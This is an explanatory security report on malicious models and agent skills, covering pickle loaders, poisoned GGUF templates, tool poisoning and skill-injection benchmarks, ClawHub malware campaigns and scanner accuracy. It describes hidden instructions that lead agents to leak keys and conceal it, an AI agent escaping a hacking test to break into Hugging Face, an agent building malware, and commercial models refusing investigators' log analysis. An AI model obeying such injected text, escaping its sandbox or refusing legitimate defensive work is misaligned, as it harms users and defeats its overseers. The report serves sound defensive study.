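Restricted loading lets a model file use only the functions on an approved list, and stops if the file requests anything else. PyTorch's restricted loader, `weights_only`, has been the default since version 2.6. Builders can add functions to the list, but they have to work out for themselves which are safe.

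PickleBall, a system by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to make a separate list of the functions a legitimate model would need. When a file refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops only if the program tries to use the placeholder. This lets a model load even if its file contains unneeded data, such as leftover training records.

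Kellas and colleagues tested four defences on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones:

| Defence | How it works | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file and looks for forbidden functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for suspicious system calls | 40 (47.6%) | 0 (0%) |
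| PyTorch `weights_only` | Allows a short fixed list of functions | 0 (0%) | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Allows a list made for each library | 0 (0%) | 51 (20.2%) |

ModelTracer missed so many models because it monitored only four system calls. It did not flag models that read or changed files without using any of those calls. Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions not on its list.

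When attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 6.3% means that most warnings are wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pickles are malicious. At ModelScan's rates, a registry would catch 89 of them but also flag about 6,300 harmless files, so only one warning in 72 would be right. Totals from real scans suggest a similar burden. By May 2026, Protect AI's scans of more than four million Hugging Face models had produced some 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). That total, which includes merely suspicious findings as well as unsafe ones, is far more than anyone could investigate by hand.

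The 37.7% figure for `weights_only` depends heavily on which libraries were sampled. All 95 blocked models came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition system YOLO. The loader opened every model from the other twelve. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, 15.4% contained at least one model the loader would block. That is probably a better guide to how often a builder will run into the problem, although it still mainly affects people who use particular tools.

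Those people may have less protection than they think. The flair library, which analyses text, turns `weights_only` off so that its models will load. One flair model, with more than a million downloads, triggers a warning from Hugging Face's pickle scanner. Kellas and colleagues determined that the model was harmless by checking its operations and then reading flair's source code, which few users would do. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models in the test without this manual inspection.

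PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to prepare a list for a library and added less than 2% to the typical loading time. It had more trouble with YOLO, loading only 19 of 63 models, often because the models used inconsistent names for the same function. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the analysis worked. PickleBall's lists are also broad, permitting 1,186 functions and classes for flair although the test models used 34. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Nobody had observed such an attack on either restricted loader when the paper appeared, but the tests with malicious models reveal little about how well the loaders would resist one.

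A ban on pickles seems reasonable for new uploads of ordinary language models, because safetensors and GGUF already serve the same purpose. Restricted loading disrupts older models and specialised libraries less than a ban would, and it is much safer than relying on a scanner. Scanning is still worth doing because it can expose known malware and give the registry a reason to look into a publisher. None of these policies covers Python files or chat templates, which need their own checks.

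### Malicious models found on Hugging Face

Most of the suspicious models found early on were pickle files, and some may have come from researchers testing the site. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published by the security firm JFrog in 2024, describes a model that tried to open a "reverse shell", a connection that lets an outsider give commands to the computer. About 20% of the models that JFrog flagged could do this, and 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Many of them, including the one JFrog described, appeared to come from a South Korean research network, so they may not all have been criminal attacks.

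In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two models that used a technique it called nullifAI. Their pickle files were deliberately broken, and Picklescan could not scan broken files properly. According to heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform*, a screenshot of Hugging Face's results showed that ClamAV and Protect AI's scanner had found no problem, while Picklescan had apparently not recognised the file as a pickle. The model that heise online described looked like a proof of concept, but the scan results are still worrying because a builder could easily take "no problem found" to mean that every scanner had read the file.

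A fake Qwen2 language model stayed on Hugging Face for three days in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) documents that it had no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The size alone was suspicious, since even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes. Some of Hugging Face's scanners had returned "No issue" and the others had not yet scanned the file. A registry can prevent the second problem by withholding new files until every scan has finished.

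A correct warning may not protect anyone either. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described a model that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe but still let people download. When Ali opened its files in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Given the number of false alarms, the registry has a reason not to block every flagged file automatically. But a file that does these things when opened is almost certainly malicious, so a registry could test flagged files this way and block those that behave like this.

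On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a campaign that an AI agent had apparently built and tested by itself. ThreatRoundup summarises the firm's report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. A new account published a fake Llama model that tried to steal passwords and access keys through Python files, two pickles and a chat template that attempted to escape its sandbox. Up-to-date versions of PyTorch and `transformers` would have stopped the pickles and the template, but not the Python files if the builder had set `trust_remote_code=True`.

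Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test run triggered the code, which posted the agent's keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later the account published a second model that contained no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The person behind the agent remains unidentified.

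The stolen data would have gone to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that watches for connections to unfamiliar addresses might not have noticed, because its model servers contact Hugging Face anyway. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the site but blocking uploads, which few of them should need.

The GGUF attacks came to light two days later. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so it found about one malicious model for every 45,000. That rate is somewhat reassuring, but the scan could have missed malicious models that didn't match the patterns it looked for.

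An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last tensor, but the chat templates were harmless until the account replaced them on 26 November. From then on, the models began every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user pasted it into PowerShell, the Windows command line. The other account, timdedid, had published three models aimed at coding agents. If the user's message contained "What is", their templates inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it.

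ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert about the files. Checking for extra data after the last tensor could have caught the Mir2k models the day they were uploaded. A template check that day would have found nothing, so a registry has to recheck templates whenever they change.

The number of infected computers was probably much lower than the more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title. That figure counts downloads, and one person can download a file several times. The Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that would start it. Even after that date, the user had to paste the command. The timdedid models could do nothing unless an agent had permission to run commands.

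All five were still online on 27 November, but Hugging Face had disabled them by the 29th. That day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file, with 173 downloads, on Ollama, another site for sharing local models. Builders who already have such a file can check it with Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, which also makes a clean copy without changing the weights. They can also set llama.cpp to use a template they have read instead of the one in the file.

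### When the registry opens the file

A registry that processes uploads takes the same risk as a builder and has more to lose. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset. The agent ran on OpenAI's models and had escaped from a test of its hacking abilities. Hugging Face published a first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a fuller one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

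Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets to process them. According to the technical timeline, the agent abused this in two steps. It first used HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets in which a file can refer to data stored elsewhere. The agent's dataset referred to files on Hugging Face's server, and the loading program returned their contents, including passwords, access tokens and its own source code. The agent then put a Jinja template into a dataset's settings. The server processed it in a way that let the template run code, much as a chat template can on an unprotected model server.

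The agent used that server to take control of its host machine, collect credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems and move into several internal clusters. It spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Investigators recovered records of roughly 17,600 of its actions from the whole campaign, most of which had achieved nothing. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when an automated system connected several security signals that might have seemed unimportant separately.

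The agent read some internal datasets and obtained several service credentials. The only customer content it accessed was solutions to two hacking benchmarks, stored in five datasets. It also read operational records of search queries made to the dataset server. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean.

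In *Hugging Face Agent Intrusion Analysis*, HiddenLayer describes finding configuration files from Hugging Face's production systems, and credentials for several services, in publicly accessible repositories. Hugging Face closed the routes the agent had used, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The rebuilding covered roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

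The timeline lists four weaknesses, none of them new: unsafe processing of datasets, access to cloud metadata, overly broad permissions and credentials that stayed valid for too long. A registry can limit the damage by opening each upload on an isolated machine that holds no lasting credentials and cannot reach internal systems. It should also plan how it will investigate an attack. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers.

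Hugging Face itself found that public models were unaltered. Builders who recorded a model's hash before 9 July, when the campaign began, can check their downloads against it.

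## How tool descriptions and skills turn an agent against its user

Opening files on an isolated machine limits what malicious code can do, but an agent can still cause harm by following plain-text instructions. Reviewers of a tool server or skill therefore have to read its instructions and decide whether an agent should follow them.

Reviewing a skill's instructions is a different job from looking for malware. Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions in places that should contain only data, such as an email, but a skill consists entirely of instructions. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for editing presentations that includes a direction to upload a backup copy to a server after every change. The upload is sensible if the server belongs to the user's company, but it is theft if the server belongs to a stranger.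 The wording is the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to find out who runs the server and what files the agent will handle.

### One request through an agent

Suppose the bookkeeper at the invoice firm asks the assistant to check the day's invoices. Li and colleagues trace how an agent loads a skill, and tool servers fit into the same sequence:

1. Before any request, the program that runs the agent collects the descriptions of all connected tools and installed skills and gives them to the model. Hostile text can enter here even if the agent never uses the component it came with.
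2. The bookkeeper makes the request, and the model chooses a skill by comparing the request with the descriptions. The publishers wrote those descriptions, so they can influence the choice.
3. The agent opens the skill's main file, and the full instructions enter the conversation. Nothing marks them as coming from a stranger.
4. If the instructions refer to other files, the agent reads those too. If they call for a script, the agent runs it, but the model normally sees only the script's output and not its code.
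5. The agent calls tools and reads the results. An invoice or a web page can also contain hostile text.

The agent acts with the firm's permissions throughout, and the skill standard does not limit a skill to the actions it declares. An optional field lets publishers list the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies this list when it authorises tools, but Anthropic's software kit for building agents ignores it, so the same skill can have different limits in different programs.

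A skill can also affect an agent after the agent stops using it. Many agents read instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md` whenever they start, and a skill that can write files can add its own instructions there. A builder who removes a suspicious skill should also check these files.

### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning works because the model reads a tool's whole description, while the user typically sees a simplified version. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term and gave two demonstrations of it on Cursor, a popular coding agent.

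For the first, the researchers built a tool that added two numbers and had an extra text field. In the tool's description, they told the agent to fill that field with Cursor's settings, which can include passwords for other servers, and with a private key for logging in to other computers. They also told it to talk about arithmetic and not mention the files. The agent complied. Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but even the expanded approval window didn't show the key.

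The second demonstration used a trustworthy email server and a malicious server with another adding tool. The malicious tool's description contained a rule to send all emails to the attacker's address. The agent followed this rule even when the user named a different recipient, and the attack worked even if nobody used the adding tool. At the invoice firm, the accounting server's publisher could redirect mail to suppliers in the same way, and the list of tools used would include only the trusted mailbox server's tools.

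Invariant Labs sells protection for agents, but it published both descriptions, so other people could repeat the tests. Programs such as Cursor can make the attack harder by showing users the full description and everything the agent is about to send. They can also record a hash of the description when the user approves it and ask for approval again if it changes, although this doesn't help if the first version was malicious.

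### How often agents obey

Two demonstrations on one agent cannot show how often the attack works. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 1,348 cases, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each case combined an ordinary request with a poisoned tool description. An attack counted as successful if the model called one of the legitimate tools to carry out the harmful action.

Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. When they failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious instruction rather than refusing it. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks that changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as an email's recipient, worked 46.7% of the time, more often than attacks that tried to make the model do something unrelated. For the invoice firm, this would be a payment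 that is correct except for the account number.

More capable models were often easier to attack. Turning on the reasoning mode of one small model, Qwen3-8b, raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues think this is because more capable models are better at following instructions, including hostile ones.

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Three tests from 2026 cover newer agents, but they put the hostile text in skills instead of tool descriptions. Schmotz and colleagues used instructions whose harm depends on context, like the backup example. In *SkillHarm* (2026), Ning, Zhang and colleagues altered skills to cause 12 kinds of harm, such as leaking data or deleting files, and checked the state of the computer afterwards. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) also counted an attack as successful if the agent only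 showed that it intended to run the malicious command, which probably raises its figures.

| Test | Where the hostile text was | Size | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | Tool descriptions | 1,348 cases | 5.1% (Qwen3-14b without reasoning) | 72.8% (o1-mini) |
| Schmotz and colleagues, February 2026 | Skill text, harmful only in some contexts | 126 cases | 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
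| Ning and colleagues, June 2026 | Skill text and scripts | 687 cases | 27.4% (Claude Code with Opus 4.7) | 86.3% (Codex with GPT-5.4) |
| *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, August 2026 | Skill files | About 2,800 runs per agent | 67.7% (Qwen Code) | 96.8% (Gemini CLI) |

Each test used its own attacks, so the rows are not directly comparable. But in the test by Ning and colleagues, every agent faced the same attacks, and the worst agent obeyed them three times as often as the best. Opus 4.7 explicitly refused in 37.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 2.8%. Opus 4.7's low rate was partly luck, because it sometimes never opened the poisoned file. When it did, 41.3% of the attacks succeeded. It also completed only 47.6% of the users' tasks with the poisoned skills, compared with 61.4% with the original ones, probably because it sometimes rejected the useful parts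 too.

A correctly finished task is weak evidence that no attack took place, because on average the agent also completed the user's task in 48.1% of the successful attacks. The bookkeeper could get an accurate comparison of invoices and orders while the agent sent the same invoices to a stranger.

Warnings in the agent's own instructions were not a reliable defence. When Ning and colleagues added a warning and repeated some of the most successful attacks, nearly all the agents still obeyed the attacker more than 70% of the time.

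When Schmotz and colleagues added a hostile sentence to a skill's description as well as its main text, the average attack success rate across three models rose from 38.7% to 52.8%, according to the paper's table, though its text gives the increase as 10.6 percentage points. Attacks that used a script succeeded in 71.8% of the context-dependent cases, compared with 53.8% for plain text, often because the model ran the script without reading it. Reviewers should therefore read the description and every script with particular care.

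A trial run can miss an attack that takes effect later. Ning and colleagues also tested skills that did no harm on first use but changed their own files so that the next use was harmful. These attacks succeeded up to 69.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused only 2.1% of them, compared with 25.3% of the immediate attacks. The test used just 12 pairs of tasks and one method of changing the files, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. A builder can block this method by making the skill's folder read-only.

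### The ClawHub campaigns

Real attackers were using skills before most of these tests appeared. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security firm Antiy, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from an account called hightower6eu. At the time, publishers needed only a GitHub account that was at least a week old.

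The security firm Koi disclosed the attacks on 1 February and named the main campaign ClawHavoc. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from that campaign. Koi updated its report, *ClawHavoc* (2026), on 16 February, raising the total to 824. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at Snyk, another security firm, separately confirmed 76 malicious skills.

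| Count | Date | What it covered | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 skills from ClawHub's history | 76 (1.9%), all confirmed by hand |
| Antiy | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's upload history | 1,184 |
| Koi, update | 16 February | A marketplace of more than 10,700 skills | 824 (about 7.7%) |

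The count of 1,184 is older than the count of 824, so 341, 824 and 1,184 are not a growing total. Antiy searched the upload history, so it included packages that ClawHub had already removed, and it may have counted several versions of the same skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted each publisher's skill once, however many versions it had. They didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged, so their count of 76 is a minimum. Li and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" 1,184 skills, but the attackers uploaded these skills themselves rather than taking over other people's work.

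The percentages also became outdated quickly because ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

These numbers are a poor guide to how many attackers there were. Twelve accounts published all 1,184 packages in Antiy's count, and two of them published 1,067 (90%). VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, found 314 malicious skills from hightower6eu alone, and that number was still growing at the time. A daily limit on uploads from new accounts would have slowed this campaign and bothered few honest publishers, although the attackers could have opened more accounts.

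### The false prerequisite

Most of the ClawHavoc skills relied on the same trick:

1. The publisher writes convincing documentation for a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency tracker. Antiy found documents of 500 to 700 lines, which an AI had probably written.
2. A section on setup claims that the skill needs a helper program.
3. For Windows, the document links to a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs cannot easily inspect. For a Mac, it provides a command to paste into the terminal.
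4. The user or the agent follows the instructions and installs malware. On Macs this was often Atomic macOS Stealer, a program for stealing passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency, which criminals can buy for about $500 to $1,000 a month.

The skill may contain only text and a link, so a malware scan of its files may find nothing wrong. Reviewers can't reject every skill that needs extra software, because many legitimate ones do. But they can check whether the skill's function requires the program, whether the link leads to the program's developer, and whether the download has a password, which is hard to justify for a free public file.

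Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one such skill, which posed as ClawHub's own command-line tool. It had 7,743 downloads when Snyk found it on 2 February. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but Snyk found a renamed copy from the same publisher later that day, so ClawHub had evidently removed the skill without blocking the publisher's account.

A few skills used other methods. Antiy describes a weather assistant that fetched the forecast and emailed it to the user, but also sent a file containing the user's access keys for paid AI services to an outside address. A reviewer who only tested whether the skill worked would have approved it. The attacks continued after February. Li and colleagues mention a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations.

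### Harm without malware

ClawHub added automated scans after the first attacks, but Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two were presented as tools for users of TradingView, a market chart site, and used the false prerequisite again with a new server and a different password stealer. A third put its malicious command in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. JFrog had reported that skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May.

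The other two contained no malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. On each use, it directed the agent to download a list of about 60 products from an outside website and always use the affiliate links provided, which pay a commission for each referral. The publisher could change what the agent recommended by editing the list, without publishing a new version of the skill.

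The other, letssendit, directed agents to put cryptocurrency into a wallet controlled by the operator. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to them. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. This let the operator sell at a profit, at those buyers' expense. Unit 42 gives no figures for the number of agents or the buyers' losses.

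Affiliate links are legal and common, and many comparison websites depend on them. The money-radar file stated, in Chinese, that the links tracked the referrer. A reviewer who opened the file could see this, but someone asking which bank to use would probably take the answer for the agent's own judgement. A registry could reasonably require that users learn about the commission before they act on the advice. Concealing it is deceptive even if every recommended bank is sound. A skill that discloses its commissions but recommends only products that pay them gives poor advice, which a registry might leave to user ratings or financial regulators.

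Disclosing the plan to users wouldn't excuse letssendit, because it misleads outside buyers, who may never have heard of ClawHub. Users who install a skill for launching tokens may understand the plan and hope to profit from it. Unit 42 calls the scheme fraudulent, and a registry has good reason to ban it even if no user complains.

Unit 42 quotes the instructions and addresses behind its findings, so the findings are fairly easy to check. But Unit 42 is not independent of Koi, because its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, now lists Koi's security product as one of its own products.

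### Malicious skills and careless ones

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. The paper counts deliberate attacks, careless code and potentially dangerous patterns as vulnerabilities because its detector cannot reliably tell them apart, so 26.1% is not the share of skills that are malicious. For example, the figure includes skills that steal passwords as well as skills that install a library without specifying the version.

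A smaller share, 5.2%, had patterns that the researchers consider strong signs of malice, such as hidden instructions or code that collects passwords. But they rated the patterns in advance and did not investigate each publisher's intentions. Skills for security testing had the highest vulnerability rate, 67.4%, partly because testing a system's defences involves many of the same actions as attacking it. The study may have missed some malicious skills because it left out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared.

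The Snyk report separates malice from carelessness more clearly. Of its 3,984 skills, 534 (13.4%) triggered a critical warning for prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download, and the 76 confirmed cases came from manual checks of flagged skills. The report counted risky habits separately, finding that 17.7% of skills on ClawHub fetched material from outside sources such as web forums and 7.1% handled passwords or keys insecurely. The developers of these skills may mean no harm, but an attacker can post malicious instructions on a forum for someone's agent to fetch. Popularity offers only partial protection. None of the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh triggered a critical warning, but 9% fetched outside material.

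One of the report's examples is a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It directed agents to check the site regularly for a new version of the skill and download it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that Moltbook's operator could use these updates to take control of the agents of 1.5 million users, as could anyone who broke into the site. They do not accuse Moltbook of an attack.

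A registry should privately warn a careless publisher and allow time to fix the problem, but it should close an attacker's account at once. If it can't tell which it is dealing with, it can hide the skill and ask for a correction. It should also check the account's other skills before restoring anything, because each of the 12 accounts in Antiy's count had published at least two malicious packages.

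## How well automated review tells bad skills from good ones

Few registries can pay people to investigate every skill, so most screen them with automated scanners. The operator has to decide whether to block a flagged skill, attach a warning to it or send it to a human reviewer. That decision depends partly on the scanner's sensitivity, which is the share of bad skills it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good skills it leaves unflagged. As with pickle files, it also depends on how rare bad skills are.

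### How ClawHub screens a skill

ClawHub's first automated check, announced in February 2026, relied on VirusTotal. OpenClaw says ClawHub packed each skill into a ZIP file and looked up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no analysis of the file, ClawHub uploaded it, and a language model called Code Insight examined it. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. The maintainers cautioned that a skill with cleverly hidden instructions might still get through.

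ClawHub has since added other kinds of evidence. A new release now goes through these steps:

1. A static analysis program searches the skill's text and scripts for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files. It doesn't run anything.
2. VirusTotal compares the bundled files and web addresses with the records of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services.
3. SkillSpector, a scanner from Nvidia, uses rules and a language model to assess what the instructions would let an agent do and whether the skill discloses it.
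4. ClawHub's own review system, ClawScan, gives these results to a language model, together with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. The model writes a summary and a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, as OpenClaw explains.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 99.6% of the verdicts that Koc and colleagues collected on 31 May 2026. According to newer OpenClaw documentation, there is now a fourth scanner, A.I.G, and a static analysis warning cannot block a skill by itself. ClawScan does not run the skill, according to an audit page on ClawHub, so it can miss behaviour that appears only when the skill is used.

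Builders can apply the same checks to skills from other catalogues, because ClawScan is also available as a command-line tool with a `clawhub` profile. They should first check that they have given SkillSpector access to a language model, because otherwise it runs without one and the results may differ from ClawHub's.

### Why the scanners rarely agree

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills. ClawScan rated 61.9% of them clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

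| Scanner | What it mainly inspects | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses | 7.75% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code | 6.57% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 48.71% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills scanned. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

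The last figure overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, but it flagged 32,856 skills in total and static analysis flagged only 4,434, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged all of them. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so their overlap of 6.5% is better evidence of disagreement.

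Much of that disagreement arises because the scanners inspect different things. If a skill has harmless-looking instructions and a password stealer among its files, VirusTotal may recognise the stealer while SkillSpector finds little to report. SkillSpector may also flag a skill that needs broad access but contains no malware for VirusTotal to find. Koc and colleagues give the example of a skill that uses the login session of a user's desktop app to copy the user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because the skill openly describes what it does.

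SkillSpector's warnings varied in how well they matched ClawScan's ratings. SkillSpector warned of data exfiltration, the sending of data to an outside party, in 2.9% of the skills that ClawScan rated clean and 3.9% of those it rated suspicious. These rates are close because harmless skills, such as email summarisers, also have to send data somewhere. Warnings about dangerous code execution separated the two groups better, appearing in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

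ClawScan's verdicts can't show which scanner is most accurate, because the model that writes them has already read the scanners' results. VirusTotal may score high on malicious skills partly because the model trusted its results. In 50 of the 206 malicious cases, no scanner had flagged the skill, and ClawScan based its verdict on other information, such as the skill's origin and moderation history. Measuring the scanners' accuracy requires people to judge the skills without seeing the results.

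### How scanner results compare with human judgement

Xiong and Zhang ran such a test on ClawHub. They could match 276 skills exactly to archived files and sampled 180 of them, 80 with at least one scanner flag and 100 with none. Two reviewers, with five and seven years' experience, judged each skill independently without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 skills and passed 111.

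The reviewers flagged a skill if it had a definite problem that warranted human review, such as a risk to privacy or money, whether or not the skill was malicious. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 276 skills. Precision is the share of a scanner's flags that the reviewers agreed with, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
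| Language-model scanner | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |

The language-model scanner found the most problems but also flagged almost one in five acceptable skills. Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed nearly four-fifths of the problems. The reviewers would still have flagged 24.16% of the skills that passed all three scanners.

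These rates are the best available for ClawHub's scanners, but they may not hold for the whole registry. The 276 skills had not changed since an archive from 20 March, so the sample excludes skills added or updated since then. The broad definition of a problem also puts VirusTotal at a disadvantage, because it is mainly meant to recognise malware.

The precision figures are the least likely to hold for other sets of skills. The three rates together imply that about 39% of the 276 skills deserved a flag. When problems are that common, even a mediocre scanner's flags will often be correct.

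### Reading the project around a skill

Marketplaces label so many skills as suspicious that either a huge number are malicious or many of the labels are false alarms. In early 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub had marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. Even the same scanner can flag very different shares of skills at different times. When Holzbauer and colleagues collected their data, VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. At the end of May, it had flagged only 8.0% of those with a result. The skills had changed between the two dates, and the scanner or its settings may have changed too.

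Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many warnings came from reading skills in isolation. A skill that collects passwords looks alarming by itself but may make sense in a project for managing servers. The researchers selected skills that both Cisco's Skill Scanner and a GPT-5.3-based analyser had flagged, and had a language model compare 2,887 of them with the GitHub projects they came from. Only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

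The result suggests that most flagged skills have an innocent explanation, but the method could miss malicious ones. An attacker who writes a skill can also write a project that makes it look legitimate. The ClawHavoc attackers produced hundreds of lines of convincing documentation, so writing such a project would not have been much work for them. The model also read only part of each project, at most 200 lines of the skill and README files and 100 lines from each of three other files.

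The definition of "suspicious" also excluded malicious skills placed in unrelated, respectable projects, because it required the skill to match its project and the project itself to look suspicious. In 121 cases (4.2%), the combined score for the skill's fit with its project and the project's maturity was low, which might be a reason to investigate.

Two researchers manually examined 18 projects and judged all of them benign, but that sample is too small to rule out a malicious share as high as 15%. The analysis also left out ClawHub, which hosts skills without a surrounding GitHub project and was the target of the best-known campaigns.

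Reading the project is still a good second check for catalogues that point to GitHub. It cost less than one cent per skill and can spare honest publishers a warning. But the registry should treat a matching project as a reason to move a skill down the review queue, not as proof that the skill is safe.

### What a flag is worth when few skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that are malicious vary. ClawScan's estimate in May was 0.3%. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own scanner on an April snapshot of 66,157 skills, then tested and manually reviewed the candidates it found. They confirmed that 627 skills, or 0.95%, were malicious.

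If 0.5% of 65,000 listings are malicious, there are 325 malicious skills. With the sensitivity (61.06%) and specificity (81.28%) from the human audit, the language-model scanner would catch about 198 of them and wrongly flag about 12,107 of the 64,675 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 198 | 12,107 | 12,305 |
| Not flagged | 127 | 52,568 | 52,695 |
| Total | 325 | 64,675 | 65,000 |

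Only 198 of the 12,305 flags, or 1.6%, are correct. A flag raises the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 62, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 415. Both results are informative, but neither comes close to establishing whether a skill is malicious.

The example is a rough guide, because the audit measured how well the scanner found problems in general. The scanner's rates for malicious skills alone could be higher or lower. Some of the 12,107 false alarms would be for careless skills that their publishers ought to fix.

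Switching to a scanner that flags fewer skills doesn't solve the problem. At the rates for static analysis, the registry would get about 3,000 false alarms and catch only 70 of the 325 malicious skills, so only 2.3% of the flags would be right. For half of the language-model scanner's flags to be right, its specificity would have to rise from 81.28% to about 99.7%.

### Blocking, warning and human review

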